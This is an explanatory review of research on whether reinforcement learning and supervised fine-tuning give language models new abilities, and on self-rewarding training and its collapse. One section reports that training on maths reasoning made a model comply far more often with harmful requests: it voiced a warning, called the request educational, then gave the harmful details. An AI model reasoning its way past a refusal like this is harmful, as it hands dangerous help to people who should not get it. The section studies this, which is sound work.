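Sun and colleagues got around this by giving partial credit. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by strips of coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. One family of puzzles asks for a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, which had already been post-trained, failed every puzzle in this family in 128 attempts.

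The team first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward soon stopped rising, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. They then rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. On 100 new puzzles of the same kind, the trained model reached 100%.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but a sceptic could argue that the model always had the ability and showed it extremely rarely. A program that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in 128. The model made 768 attempts per training step, or about 350,000 during the long wait, so training could have found and rewarded such a program many times.

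This reply could explain away almost any result. Yue and colleagues accept that even random words would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts, so their claim needs a practical limit on attempts. They chose limits of up to 1,024. By that sort of standard, Qwen3-4B gained an ability, although it built that ability from general knowledge of programming and learned a lot from the test cases.

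The method did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the model still never wrote a complete program. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles resembled the target. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for the tape sequences, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

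A teacher can also help a model solve problems that it could not solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) selects problems just beyond a model's reach, gives the model a small amount of guidance from a teacher, and then uses rewards to make the new reasoning reliable. This extended the range of problems that the model could solve when given many attempts. But the guidance must account for some of the gain, so the result does not show what rewards can do alone.

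### New combinations of old skills

People often acquire an ability by combining things they can already do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can help a model do the same, using functions that change strings of letters. For example, if g doubles each letter and f reverses the string, g turns "abc" into "aabbcc", which f turns into "ccbbaa". Yuan and colleagues conclude that models learn new skills by composing old ones.

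*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same functions. It first fine-tuned models on worked examples, then rewarded them only for the correct final string. The second stage substantially improved their accuracy on combinations they had not seen, including longer ones. The models trained from scratch on letter puzzles failed at this, but they had learned only two operations, so the greater variety of functions may explain much of the difference.

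Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, training on gravity, moving containers and other complications separately. On some new combinations, such as gravity in a moving container, the share of fully correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70%. The model still scored near zero on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

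*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from several of the same researchers, reported less encouraging results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on single skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often combine two skills by joining two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect them.

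Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied how the structure of a combination affects its difficulty. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The expression (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 is balanced, with two halves that the player can work out separately, while 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)) = 3 is nested on the right, with each step inside the last. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on those nested on the right, perhaps because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the outer numbers before working out the inner ones.

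A more ordinary process could also make new problems solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes single steps more reliable, which lets the model complete longer chains of steps. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts.

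This example supports both the view that training gives access to ability and the view that it adds ability. The model could already do every step, but it could not solve the problem in practice until it was trained. A small improvement in familiar skills can therefore let a model solve problems well beyond those it used to solve, as long as they need no step that it lacks.

The result of post-training still depends heavily on the base model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that RLVR can make a weak base model worse. If flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by luck and the correct reasoning is rare, the rewards may strengthen the flawed reasoning instead.

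### One push for every question

A further way to study the question is to look at what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared the internal activity of 18 models before and after fine-tuning. For an input x, they split the change in activity at each layer into two parts:

F(x) = average change over all inputs + remainder specific to x

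The experiments mostly used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. On 17 tasks that tested knowledge and reasoning, keeping only the part of their effect that was the same for all inputs preserved 85% of the gain on average. Removing that part still left 61% of the gain, so the gain did not depend entirely on it.

The researchers then trained the common part directly by learning one fixed list of numbers for each layer and adding it for every question. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. Because the addition is identical for every question, the ability to distinguish between questions must come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the capacity for such tasks and only needs to be steered in the right direction.

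The researchers also taught the models a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words, neither of which the models could have known from pretraining. The fixed push worked as well as LoRA on these tasks too, so it can store new information as well as bring out an old ability. The researchers therefore count a gain as an existing capacity only if it extends to inputs that were not in the training data. Their conclusion is also limited because most of the 18 models had already been instruction-tuned, and the tasks did not involve the long reinforcement learning runs that most of this dispute is about.

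### Reading out what a model represents

Post-training can also make it harder for a model to use information it has. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal activity. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and the models often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

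Post-training made these answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34. This measure of how well a judge tells two things apart is zero when the judge has no ability to do so and negative when it gets them the wrong way round. Post-training helped on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. The probes could already read the truth from the base models almost perfectly, but several of those models answered badly until post-training corrected them.

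A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model could ever have used it. Simple counts of words and phrases also separated the human and AI texts well, so the probe itself may have learned much of the judgment. The results for negated statements are better evidence of access, because the model's own answers improved.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers were now reversed on chat messages, which the added examples did not cover. A probe trained on news texts in the base model, before fine-tuning, made the same mistake on the chats. The 2,000 examples had taught the model to rely on a distinction it already represented.

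## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

Suppose a developer has 20,000 mathematics problems and wants to use them to make a model reason better about everything, including biology and programming. The developer can train the model to copy worked solutions, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or let it try the problems and reward correct answers, which is reinforcement learning (RL). The best-known answer to which generalises better is the title of a paper by Chu and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Later experiments suggest that much of the difference came from which examples the models copied and how long they trained on them. But in several of these experiments, the best examples came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

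### The two objectives

In SFT, the model sees a problem x and a worked solution made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training lowers the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the solution's next token. A token that the model expected with 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it expected with 1% probability adds 4.6. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so training pushes about ten times as hard on the unexpected token. SFT therefore changes a model most where the solution does something the model would not have done.

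GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, starts from several attempts by the model at the same problem. It converts the reward r for each attempt into an advantage:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries 17 × 24 four times and gets 408 once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong attempt's is −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If three of the four attempts had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of about 0.58, so a correct attempt affects the update more when correct attempts are rare.

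GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. For each token, it maximises

min(w·A, clip(w)·A)

where w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and clip(w) keeps this ratio within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in the correct attempt had a probability of 50%, the model gains nothing more by raising it above 60%. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model.

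GRPO and SFT are similar. If GRPO ignored the wrong attempts and gave the correct one a weight of 1, it would be SFT on an answer the model generated itself. The methods differ in where the answers come from, whether training makes wrong answers less likely, and whether new answers are generated as the model changes.

### Why practice may change a model less

RL may disturb less of what a model learned earlier than SFT does, because it mostly changes the balance between things the model already does. If a model begins 1% of its solutions with "Hmm", there is only about a 4% chance that any of four attempts will begin that way, and GRPO can't reinforce the word if none of them do. If SFT trained the model on another model's solutions, and those always began with "Hmm", it would push the model strongly towards that word.

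*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that supports this explanation. Huan and colleagues found that their RL-trained models stayed closer to the base model than their SFT models did. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL when a model learned a new task, and that the forgetting was associated with a larger shift in the model's probabilities.

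The penalty for moving away from the original model can't fully explain RL's advantage over imitation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a model using RL without this penalty, and it still improved on tests outside mathematics.

Keeping old abilities is also different from gaining new ones, since a model that never changed would keep them all. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure only how well a model keeps its old abilities. These comparisons often start from instruction-tuned models, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the new training from those of the earlier tuning.

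### The original claim

One of Chu and colleagues' tasks was a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a later test. According to Lin and colleagues, the SFT models did well under the training rules but often failed when the instructions or images changed, while the RL models were more robust. However, the RL models had started from an SFT checkpoint, so the experiment compared imitation alone with imitation followed by RL.

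Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern with more realistic tasks. Their models trained on mathematics with RL also improved at other kinds of reasoning and at tasks that need little reasoning. The SFT models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

### Learning the task but ignoring the instructions

Lin and colleagues repeated the card experiment with 10,000 of the original 800,000 examples. They also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search program supplied 3,981 example moves, always named up, down, left and right. In the tests, the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Success under the new names rose briefly during SFT and then usually fell to almost zero.

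To find out why, the researchers kept the new prompts but scored the answers by the old rules, so a model told to write 1 for up succeeded only if it wrote "up". On Sokoban, the models did about as well on this test as under the training rules, and so did a Llama model on the card game. These models had learned the task but ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

Suppose the cards are a king, a 6 and two 4s. If the king counts as 10, the answer is 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24. If it counts as 5, that sum gives 19, and the answer is 4 × 6 × (5 − 4) = 24. A model trained only with kings worth 10 has never had to use the rule, so it may give the first answer both times.

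Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the rules during training. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words as names for the moves and gave their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of card values. The models then did much better with unfamiliar names and values, and about as well as before under the training rules. When they were scored by the old rules, their success rate collapsed, as expected if they were now following the prompt. For these two games, much of the apparent memorisation came from the training examples rather than from SFT itself.

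Models trained to copy only answers did much worse on harder puzzles, which had larger grids, more boxes or five cards. Adding chains of thought to the training examples helped considerably, and when the rules were varied as well, SFT matched or beat RL in these tests. But the chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had trained with RL on the same game. They took 16 of its attempts at each problem and kept the correct ones, so SFT did as well as RL here partly by copying the results of RL.

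### Imitation can look worse before it looks better

Ren and colleagues suspected that some earlier studies had stopped SFT too soon. They had Qwen3-32B write solutions, with its full reasoning, to 20,480 mathematics problems and kept one correct solution to each. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the set eight times, in 640 steps.

After one pass through the data, the results looked much like those of Huan and colleagues. Mathematics had improved a great deal, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, had risen only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%. By the end of training, the LiveCodeBench score was 55.1% and the IFEval score was 68.9%.

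The lowest point came even earlier, after 20 steps. In three repeated runs, the average score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, fell from about 42% to 29% at that point and ended at 63%. Over the same period, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 and then shrank to 9,000. The model seems to have learned to reason at length before it learned to stop, so many answers at the low point were probably cut off by the 32,768-token limit.

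The model regained its ability to follow instructions while training only on mathematics, so the early training probably had not erased that ability. Not every model recovered it. The score of Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, rose from 29.5% to 66.4% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam in many subjects, but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval.

### What the solutions contain

Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model on other material. The table includes the solutions with the reasoning removed, short human-written solutions to the same problems, and Qwen3-32B's reasoning about the number game Countdown. The last row is for GRPO on the same mathematics problems.

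| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Solutions with full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Solutions with the reasoning removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Short solutions by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Reasoning about Countdown | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
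| GRPO | 86.6% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 70.9% | 65.9% |

Answer format inflated the gains of several other base models, so it might explain some of these gains too. The solutions with the reasoning removed have the same answer format and final answers as the full solutions, but they raised the GPQA-Diamond score by only 4.2 points, compared with 19.2 for the full solutions, and the LiveCodeBench score by 2.8 points, compared with 17.6. Format can therefore explain only a small part of the gains on these two tests. It could explain more on MMLU-Pro, where the solutions without reasoning produced over half of the gain. The size of the GPQA-Diamond gain is uncertain, because the base model scored 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% in the repeated runs.

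Training on the short human-written solutions made the model worse on all five tests, including mathematics. These solutions were of mixed quality and often left out steps. A researcher who used only this data could easily conclude that SFT does not generalise.

Training on Countdown puzzles raised scores in science and programming, although the puzzles contain neither. The reasoning on these puzzles often involves trying something, checking it and going back, and this method probably carried over. The scientific knowledge must have come from pretraining, as expected under the first view.

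Weaker models gained much less or got worse. Training on reasoning about Countdown raised the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but less capable base model, only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA-Diamond after training on the full mathematics solutions. In one answer, it repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it reached the length limit.

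Ren and colleagues think that small models imitate the length of the reasoning without learning how it works. This is plausible, but Qwen3-1.7B's answers on GPQA-Diamond still averaged about 28,000 tokens at the end of training, and its score was far below the 25% expected from guessing. It probably often gave no answer, so this score is a poor measure of how well it reasoned. Training did help on MMLU-Pro, where the model's score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

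Training on programming also transferred to mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 programming solutions, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics solutions.

### A few solutions many times

Ren and colleagues also trained one model for eight passes over 2,500 solutions and another for one pass over 20,000. Both trained for 640 steps with 32 solutions per step. The model trained on fewer solutions scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, and the other scored 46.8%. On AIME 2024, they scored 61.7% and 48.0% respectively.

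The run that trained on all 20,480 solutions eight times scored 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The smaller set produced about four-fifths of the gain with an eighth of the solutions and training. Too much repetition can lower scores, as happened on most tests, including mathematics, after 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

Hou and colleagues found the opposite in a larger experiment. With the total amount of training fixed, models trained once on about 138,000 different solutions did better outside mathematics than models trained several times on fewer solutions. Both results could be true if a model needs some repetition to learn long solutions at all, and after that gains more from new ones. But this is only a guess, because the two teams used different base models, solutions and learning rates.

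### Imitation against practice on the same problems

Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all three reasoning tests outside mathematics. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test, it scored 66.0% against GRPO's 19.7%. Results on other abilities were mixed.

The transfer ratio from mathematics to the three outside reasoning tests is about 0.2 for SFT and 0.7 for GRPO, so RL transfers better by this measure. However, the SFT model scored higher on all three of those tests and on both mathematics tests. Its ratio is lower mainly because its mathematics scores improved so much.

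This comparison does not show that SFT is the better method. The SFT model was trained on solutions from a larger model that had already learned to reason at length, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts and their scores. The two methods also used different amounts of compute, and GRPO might have done better with other settings or longer training.

### The effect on refusals

The training that improved reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The base model complied fully with 20.0% of them. After SFT on the full mathematics solutions, which contained nothing harmful, it complied with 53.7%. After SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning, it complied with 23.3%, so most of the increase seems to come from the reasoning.

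The base model often refused in a sentence or two, while the trained model often started with a warning, reasoned that the request could have an educational purpose, and then gave the harmful details. An automated search found phrases of this kind in 6.3% of the base model's responses and 67.3% of the trained model's. Longer reasoning has more room for such phrases, which may explain some of the difference.

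Ren and colleagues suggest that the solutions teach a model to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that the model then treats a refusal as one more obstacle. They haven't tested this directly. Their comparison with GRPO didn't test refusals either, so it can't show whether RL would have avoided the problem.

### Giving imitation as much data as practice

GRPO usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT datasets often have one solution per problem. Hou and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference in how well the two generalise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Its average score rose from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics tests and from 33.8 to 43.8 on 12 tests outside mathematics.

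They then used SFT to train copies of the base model on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained with GRPO.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Answers per problem | Average outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 8 | 43.8 |
| SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B | 1 | 34.9 |
| SFT on answers from the GRPO-trained model | 1 | 38.7 |
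| SFT on 70% GRPO-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 1 | 40.1 |
| SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B | about 8 | 36.7 |
| SFT on answers from the GRPO-trained model | about 8 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 8 | 44.4 |

With about 138,000 answers, SFT therefore did as well as RL. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of each average is about 0.4 points and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL.

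About 99,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong. GRPO makes a model less likely to write answers like these, whereas SFT makes it more likely to. Yet when Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones, the average did not improve (43.4, compared with 43.7 before). This suggests that RL's ability to learn from mistakes is not essential for good generalisation. Copying wrong answers may have done no harm because much of their reasoning was sound: two language models rated the reasoning as largely correct in most of a sample of them.

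### Why more answers to the same problems might help

Hou and colleagues think that extra answers help by showing the model methods it would otherwise rarely see. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as proof by contradiction or the pigeonhole principle, and ended up with 138 methods. In the data from the GRPO-trained model, the number of methods that appeared at least 100 times rose from 101 with one answer per problem to 132 with eight.

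A model trained only on solutions that used common methods used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, compared with 550 times for a model trained on all kinds of solution. Among correct answers, the numbers were 40 and 108. Rare methods in the training data therefore seem to affect what a model does later. But the models differed much more in correct uses than in total uses, so part of the difference in correct uses must have come from something else that made the answers more accurate.

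A theorem about a very simple network is meant to support this explanation. In this network, RL learns all K methods for a problem equally well because it rewards any correct answer. SFT is certain to generalise only to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers, and does badly on those that make up less than 1/K. With 100 methods, 1/log K is about 0.22, so at most four methods could reach that share at once. More answers from the same source would not increase a rare method's share of the data, so the theorem does not explain why a larger dataset helped.

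### Copying the results of practice

The source of the data mattered more than the amount. The 138,000 answers based on Qwen3-14B raised the average by only 2.9 points, while the same number of answers from the GRPO-trained model raised it by 9.9. Hou and colleagues therefore had to run RL before they could match it through SFT. Their result shows that the SFT objective can produce a model that generalises well, but it does not show that developers can skip RL.

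The GRPO-trained model's answers probably worked better for SFT because they came from a model trained from the same base model as the one being fine-tuned. The base model would already be more likely to produce similar solutions, so SFT would have to change it less. This supports the idea that generalisation depends more on the source of the answers than on the training objective.

It is harder to explain why copying a stronger model worked so well for Ren and colleagues but so badly for Hou and colleagues, who trained on each dataset only once and used a fifth of the learning rate. Ren and colleagues had found that one pass at this lower rate made SFT look worse than it was. The models that copied Qwen3-14B may therefore have stopped training while their scores were still low, although one might expect 138,000 answers to be enough to get past that stage. Qwen2.5-7B is also a weaker base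 model than Qwen3-14B-Base.

### Scores below guessing

Answer format may account for much of the gain that Hou and colleagues report for RL. Four of the 12 tests outside mathematics contributed 8.8 points of the 10-point average gain, and the other eight improved by only 1.7 points on average. The four included ACPBench, the planning test that inflated a transfer score in the study by Huan and colleagues, and MMLU-Pro. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing would give, but Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same model.

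The comparison between SFT and RL has a similar problem. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant of it. Random guessing would score much higher, so the marking program probably found no answer in most of the responses. Without these two tests, the averages are 37.5 for the base model, 41.7 for this SFT model and 44.7 for the RL model. RL is still ahead, but its lead over SFT shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

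Some of the benefit of training on more answers may therefore have come from learning to write answers in a format the program could read. The average scores don't distinguish this from better reasoning. Ren and colleagues' gains on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench are more convincing because they also ran a check with the reasoning removed.

### How much data each choice needs

The three studies suggest several ways to make training generalise more broadly. These methods differ in how many examples they used and who has to produce the examples.

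| Choice | Data in the experiment | What improved | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the rules in the prompt | 3,981 Sokoban moves or 10,000 card problems | Following unfamiliar rules | A search program or an existing dataset |
| Include the full reasoning | 20,480 solutions, eight times each | Science and programming | A larger model |
| Repeat a small set of solutions | 2,500 solutions, eight times each | Science and programming, by slightly less | A larger model |
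| Copy many answers per problem | About 138,000 answers | Average of 12 tests outside mathematics | Mostly an RL-trained copy of the same model |
| Use RL | About 138,000 attempts at 17,391 problems | The same average, by about as much | The model itself |

Smaller amounts may also work, because the researchers tried only a few sizes. Varying the rules probably takes the least work, since a program can replace the names in existing examples, but it helps only with the kinds of change the developer thinks to include.

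A developer with a capable base model and a stronger model to copy can get broad gains from a few thousand solutions. Without a stronger model, SFT saves little work. Hou and colleagues first had their model make about 138,000 attempts during RL, then sampled up to 128 more answers per problem to build even their smaller SFT datasets. RL needs no worked solutions, but it needs problems whose answers a program can check and a model that already solves some of them.

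## Whether models can extend their training with their own feedback

The methods compared so far all use material from outside the model, such as worked solutions or an answer key. This material becomes harder to produce as a model approaches the ability of the experts who write it. Researchers have therefore tried training models on their own feedback, by having them write examples, score their own answers or correct their own mistakes.

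It is not obvious why training a model on its own feedback should help. Everything a model writes comes from its weights, its prompt and some random numbers. If none of these contains the year the Quillon Museum opened, writing more about the museum will not supply it.

But a model can improve without learning any new fact about the world. It can train on conclusions it has drawn from text in its prompt, as in the experiments with invented facts. It can also pick out its better answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of nine attempts will be right about 73% of the time, so training the model to give the majority answer should improve it. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and the same training will make it worse.

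### Writing its own examples

*Self-Instruct* (2022) is an early version of the idea, in which a language model generates instructions for instruction tuning. Some of these examples will be useless or wrong, and the examples alone don't show which ones.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, therefore rewarded a model for writing examples that turned out to help. When the aim is to learn the facts in a passage, their method, SEAL, works as follows:

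1. The model reads the passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it.
2. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the passage and those statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on writing the set whose copy scored best.
5. The process repeats with new passages.

The experiment ran two rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, each with 50 passages and five sets of statements per passage. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly after learning either one passage at a time or 200 together.

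| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's statements, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's statements, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on the model's own statements helped even before SEAL, and the gain for single passages roughly doubled once the model had learned to write better ones. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is too small to mean much. With 200 passages, even the statements the model wrote before SEAL worked slightly better than GPT-4.1's, perhaps because a model learns more easily from text it was already likely to write.

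SEAL still relies heavily on outside material. People wrote the passages that contain the facts, and the rewards depend on questions with reference answers. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 trials would take four to six hours if run one after another. When the model learned a series of passages one at a time, its accuracy on the earlier ones also gradually declined.

In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train on ARC's grid puzzles, for example by rotating the example grids or changing the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 trials (72.5%), compared with 20% before SEAL. But the trials covered only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that the model could solve with the best hand-chosen settings. The result shows that a model can learn to choose good settings, but it is weak evidence of how many new puzzles the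 model could solve.

### Voting on its own answers

Majority voting can also provide rewards without reference answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Attempts that gave this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The model then trains on these rewards with GRPO or a similar algorithm.

Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 eight times and answers 408 five times, 398 twice and 418 once. The vote rewards the correct answer, as an answer key would. Now suppose it answers 398 five times and 408 three times. The vote rewards the mistake, so the model makes it more often, and the next vote is even more likely to reward it. In both cases the average reward starts at 5/8 and rises towards 1, so a developer who looks only at the reward can't tell whether the model is learning the correct answer or the mistake.

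When there are two possible answers and three attempts, the average push towards an answer that the model gives with probability p is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

according to Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. At p = 0.6, F is 0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. The push is zero at exactly one half and fades again as the model becomes certain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) and *Co-RL* (2026) also prove that this kind of training reinforces whichever answer the model already favours, whether or not it is right.

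When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If three of eight attempts are right and the other five all give different wrong answers, the right answer wins. Voting therefore works best when a model's wrong answers differ from one another.

### Agreement between languages

Asking the same question in different languages is one way to get a model's mistakes to disagree. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, trained models on 1,000 English questions from GSM8K without their answers. The model translated each question into other languages and answered every version 32 times. The reward for an answer y was

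R = log q(y)

where q(y) is the share of attempts that gave y, averaged over all the languages.

Suppose the right answer is 12, and the model gives 12 in 90% of its English attempts but only 30% of its Bengali ones. The rest give 15. A vote among the Bengali answers alone would reward 15. Averaged over both languages, 12 has a share of 60% and 15 has 40%, so their rewards, the natural logarithms of these shares, are −0.51 and −0.92. Bengali attempts that give 12 now get a higher reward than those that give 15, so the model's more accurate English answers help correct its Bengali ones.

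The average score across the languages tested rose by 7.8 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, 15.1 points for one with 7 billion and 21.7 points for one with 14 billion. But the smallest model's score in English fell from 52.4% to 50.3%, and the 7-billion-weight model's score in Swahili fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

Some of these gains may come from answer format. Before training, the 7-billion-weight model scored 40.2% in Spanish, below the much smaller model's 48.8%, and the smaller model also scored higher in Russian. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so the marking program may have missed many of the larger model's answers. Comparing two rewards gives better evidence, since format problems should affect both. Rewarding agreement across languages raised the 7-billion-weight model's average by 15.4 points, compared with 4.6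 points for rewarding agreement within each language.

Elhady and colleagues also trained the smallest model in Bengali alone. It gained 16.8 points in Bengali and an average of 4.0 in languages it had not trained on. The 7-billion-weight model gained 23.8 and 15.6 points, so much more of its improvement carried over to other languages. Training the larger model in both Bengali and French gave a smaller gain in those two languages (15.7 points) but a larger one in the others (18.2).

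The Bengali gain is hard to explain by voting alone. With a single language, the formula rewards only agreement among the Bengali answers. Before training, the small model's majority answer over 32 Bengali attempts was right for 16.4% of the test questions, but after training its single answers were right about 29% of the time. The model must have learned something besides which answer was most common, such as how to finish a Bengali solution or write the answer in a readable form.

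The training also reduced the benefit of voting. Before training in all the languages, voting over 32 attempts raised the small model's average from 33.0% to 37.7%. Afterwards, it raised the average only from 40.9% to 43.7%, because the attempts had become more alike.

### Collapse

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself usually helps at first and then does harm. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards based on voting with rewards based on confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, though it collapsed sooner with some than with others. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's original preferences, which helps only where the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

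In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. This is the best possible strategy for a model rewarded for agreeing with itself, but the formula above doesn't predict it. If the model simply moved towards its most likely answer to each problem, it would settle on different answers for different problems. He and colleagues also found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more.

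Ding explains both facts by dividing a model's weights into those that affect only one problem and those that affect all of them, such as weights that encode a general preference for a particular number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to it. Training on each problem also changes the shared weights. At first these changes mostly cancel because the model favours different answers to different problems, but chance leaves a slight imbalance towards one answer. The shared weights then make that answer a little more likely on every problem, which makes the next change in that direction larger. If enough problems are still unsettled, this continues until the model gives the same answer to all of them.

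In simulations of this process, collapse began when

λ² × N × ln(F_max / F_start) ≈ 2.6

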